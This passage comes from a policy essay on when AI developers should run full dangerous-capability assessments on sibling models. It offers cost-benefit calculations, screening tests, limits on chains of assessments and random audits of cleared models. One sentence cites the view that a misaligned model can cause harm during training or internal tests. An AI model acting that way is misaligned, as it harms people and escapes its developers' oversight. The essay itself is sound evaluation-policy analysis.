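The bell curve also understates the risk from models far below the threshold, because it leaves out the chance that evaluators misunderstood the reference model altogether. A 0.2% chance of such a mistake would add $1 million to the expected benefit, far more than the curve gives for the sibling at 40. But if the same team repeats the same flawed test on the sibling, q will be close to zero, so a different method or an outside evaluator would help more.

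Existing safeguards affect q too. OpenAI already treats GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna as High in biology, so confirming that rating would change little, while a test for Critical could change much more.

A good test can also correct exaggerated fears. The Active Site trial found no significant effect on success across its three core tasks, which surprised most experts and forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that estimates of biological risk converged after forecasters saw the results and one another's forecasts. The rule above counts only the harm avoided, so it undervalues a test that lets a developer remove unnecessary restrictions.

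Whether a developer has reason to test depends heavily on who pays for the harm. If the developer expects to bear only 1% of it, through lawsuits or lost business, H is $10 million to the developer. It would then test only if p were above 60%, although testing would benefit society whenever p was above 0.6%. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, about half the cost of the Active Site trial, so fines alone may not be enough to make the developer test whenever society would benefit.

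Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model can cause harm during training or internal tests. Testing during training could also reduce C by avoiding the $2 million delay in the example, which would lower the break-even chance to 0.2%. The developer would still have to check that the finished model hadn't changed materially.

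### Cheaper alternatives

Developers already use some measures between a full assessment and a bare comparison.

| Measure | Current use |
|---|---|
| Full tests only in domains near an alert threshold | Partial: Google ran extra cyber tests on two Flash models, but mentions none for 3.8 Flash |
| A dangerous-capability screen for every release | OpenAI, for models its frameworks cover; optional at Google |
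| Publishing the comparison | Google publishes its conclusion without the scores; Anthropic's Risk Reports must include evaluation results |
| Fixed limits on chains | Partial: Google compares later versions with a fully assessed model, but sets no time limit |
| Occasional full tests of cleared models | Not a stated policy at Google, Anthropic or OpenAI |

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) recommends starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Its lead authors work at the European AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. In the cheapest test in their cybersecurity example, evaluators show a model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that clearly fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed against a real target. If a model succeeds, evaluators can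 use a more realistic benchmark, then one with many more flaws.

Suppose a sibling has a 0.5% chance of being above the threshold. A screen costs $50,000, catches 80% of models above the threshold, and wrongly flags 5% of those below it. The developer fully assesses only the models that the screen flags. With the earlier invented numbers:

| Policy | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net benefit |
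|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Full assessment | $2.5 million | $3 million | −$0.5 million |
| Screen first | $2 million | $0.2 million | $1.8 million |

The screen remains the better first step until p reaches about 2.7%. Beyond that, the expected loss from the models it misses exceeds the savings from skipping full assessments. On the bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, p reaches 2.7% at an estimated capability of about 50, which is the alert threshold. Different assumptions would move this point, but a screen would still be enough far below the threshold, and a full assessment would still become worthwhile near it.

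Shortened screening tests work better for knowledge than for long tasks. Hugging Face reports that evaluators can cut the computation for some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. A shortened test that ranks models correctly may still be poor at measuring how far each model is from a threshold.

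A screen should also record cost, since a low price can make up for lower ability. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for measuring expected cost. Suppose a flagship model costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while its sibling costs $4 and succeeds 8% of the time. A success then costs an average of $100 with the flagship ($20 ÷ 0.2) and $50 with the sibling ($4 ÷ 0.08).

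Publishing the comparison takes little work because the developer has already made it. A missing score, such as the RE-Bench score for Gemini 3.6 Flash, may cost little to get. At the prices Hugging Face gives, ten passes through RE-Bench would cost at most $8,400 in GPU time, plus the cost of staff and of running the model. The developer can publish the scores and keep the questions secret so that later models don't train on them.

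A limit on how many later models can rely on one assessment would force a new assessment even if the developer noticed no material gain in capability. Google relied on its assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro for four later models. A limit of three would have required a full assessment of one of the two released on 21 July. If Google had chosen 3.6 Flash, it might have learned three weeks earlier whether the Flash line had reached the CBRN alert threshold. Such limits are arbitrary, but outsiders can check whether a company has followed them.

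Slow human studies could run on a fixed schedule. The organizer of the Active Site trial considers a trial for every release infeasible and proposes about two a year, with benchmarks in between. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so it could include a sibling model as well as a flagship, though each model would need enough participants for a reliable result. This plan suits models that the developer can restrict after release, but not open-weight models or cases where even a few months of extra risk would be intolerable.

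A developer could measure how often results from one model fail to carry over to another by occasionally running full tests on models it had cleared without them. It could choose these models at random and test them after release to avoid delay. But if six such tests found no model above a threshold, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/6)). Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence would take 59 tests without a failure.

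No developer is likely to run 59 such tests soon, so companies would have to pool their results. They could also learn more from each test by predicting the sibling's score in every domain beforehand and recording the error. A score 12 points higher than predicted would reveal a weakness in the method even if the score were still below the threshold.
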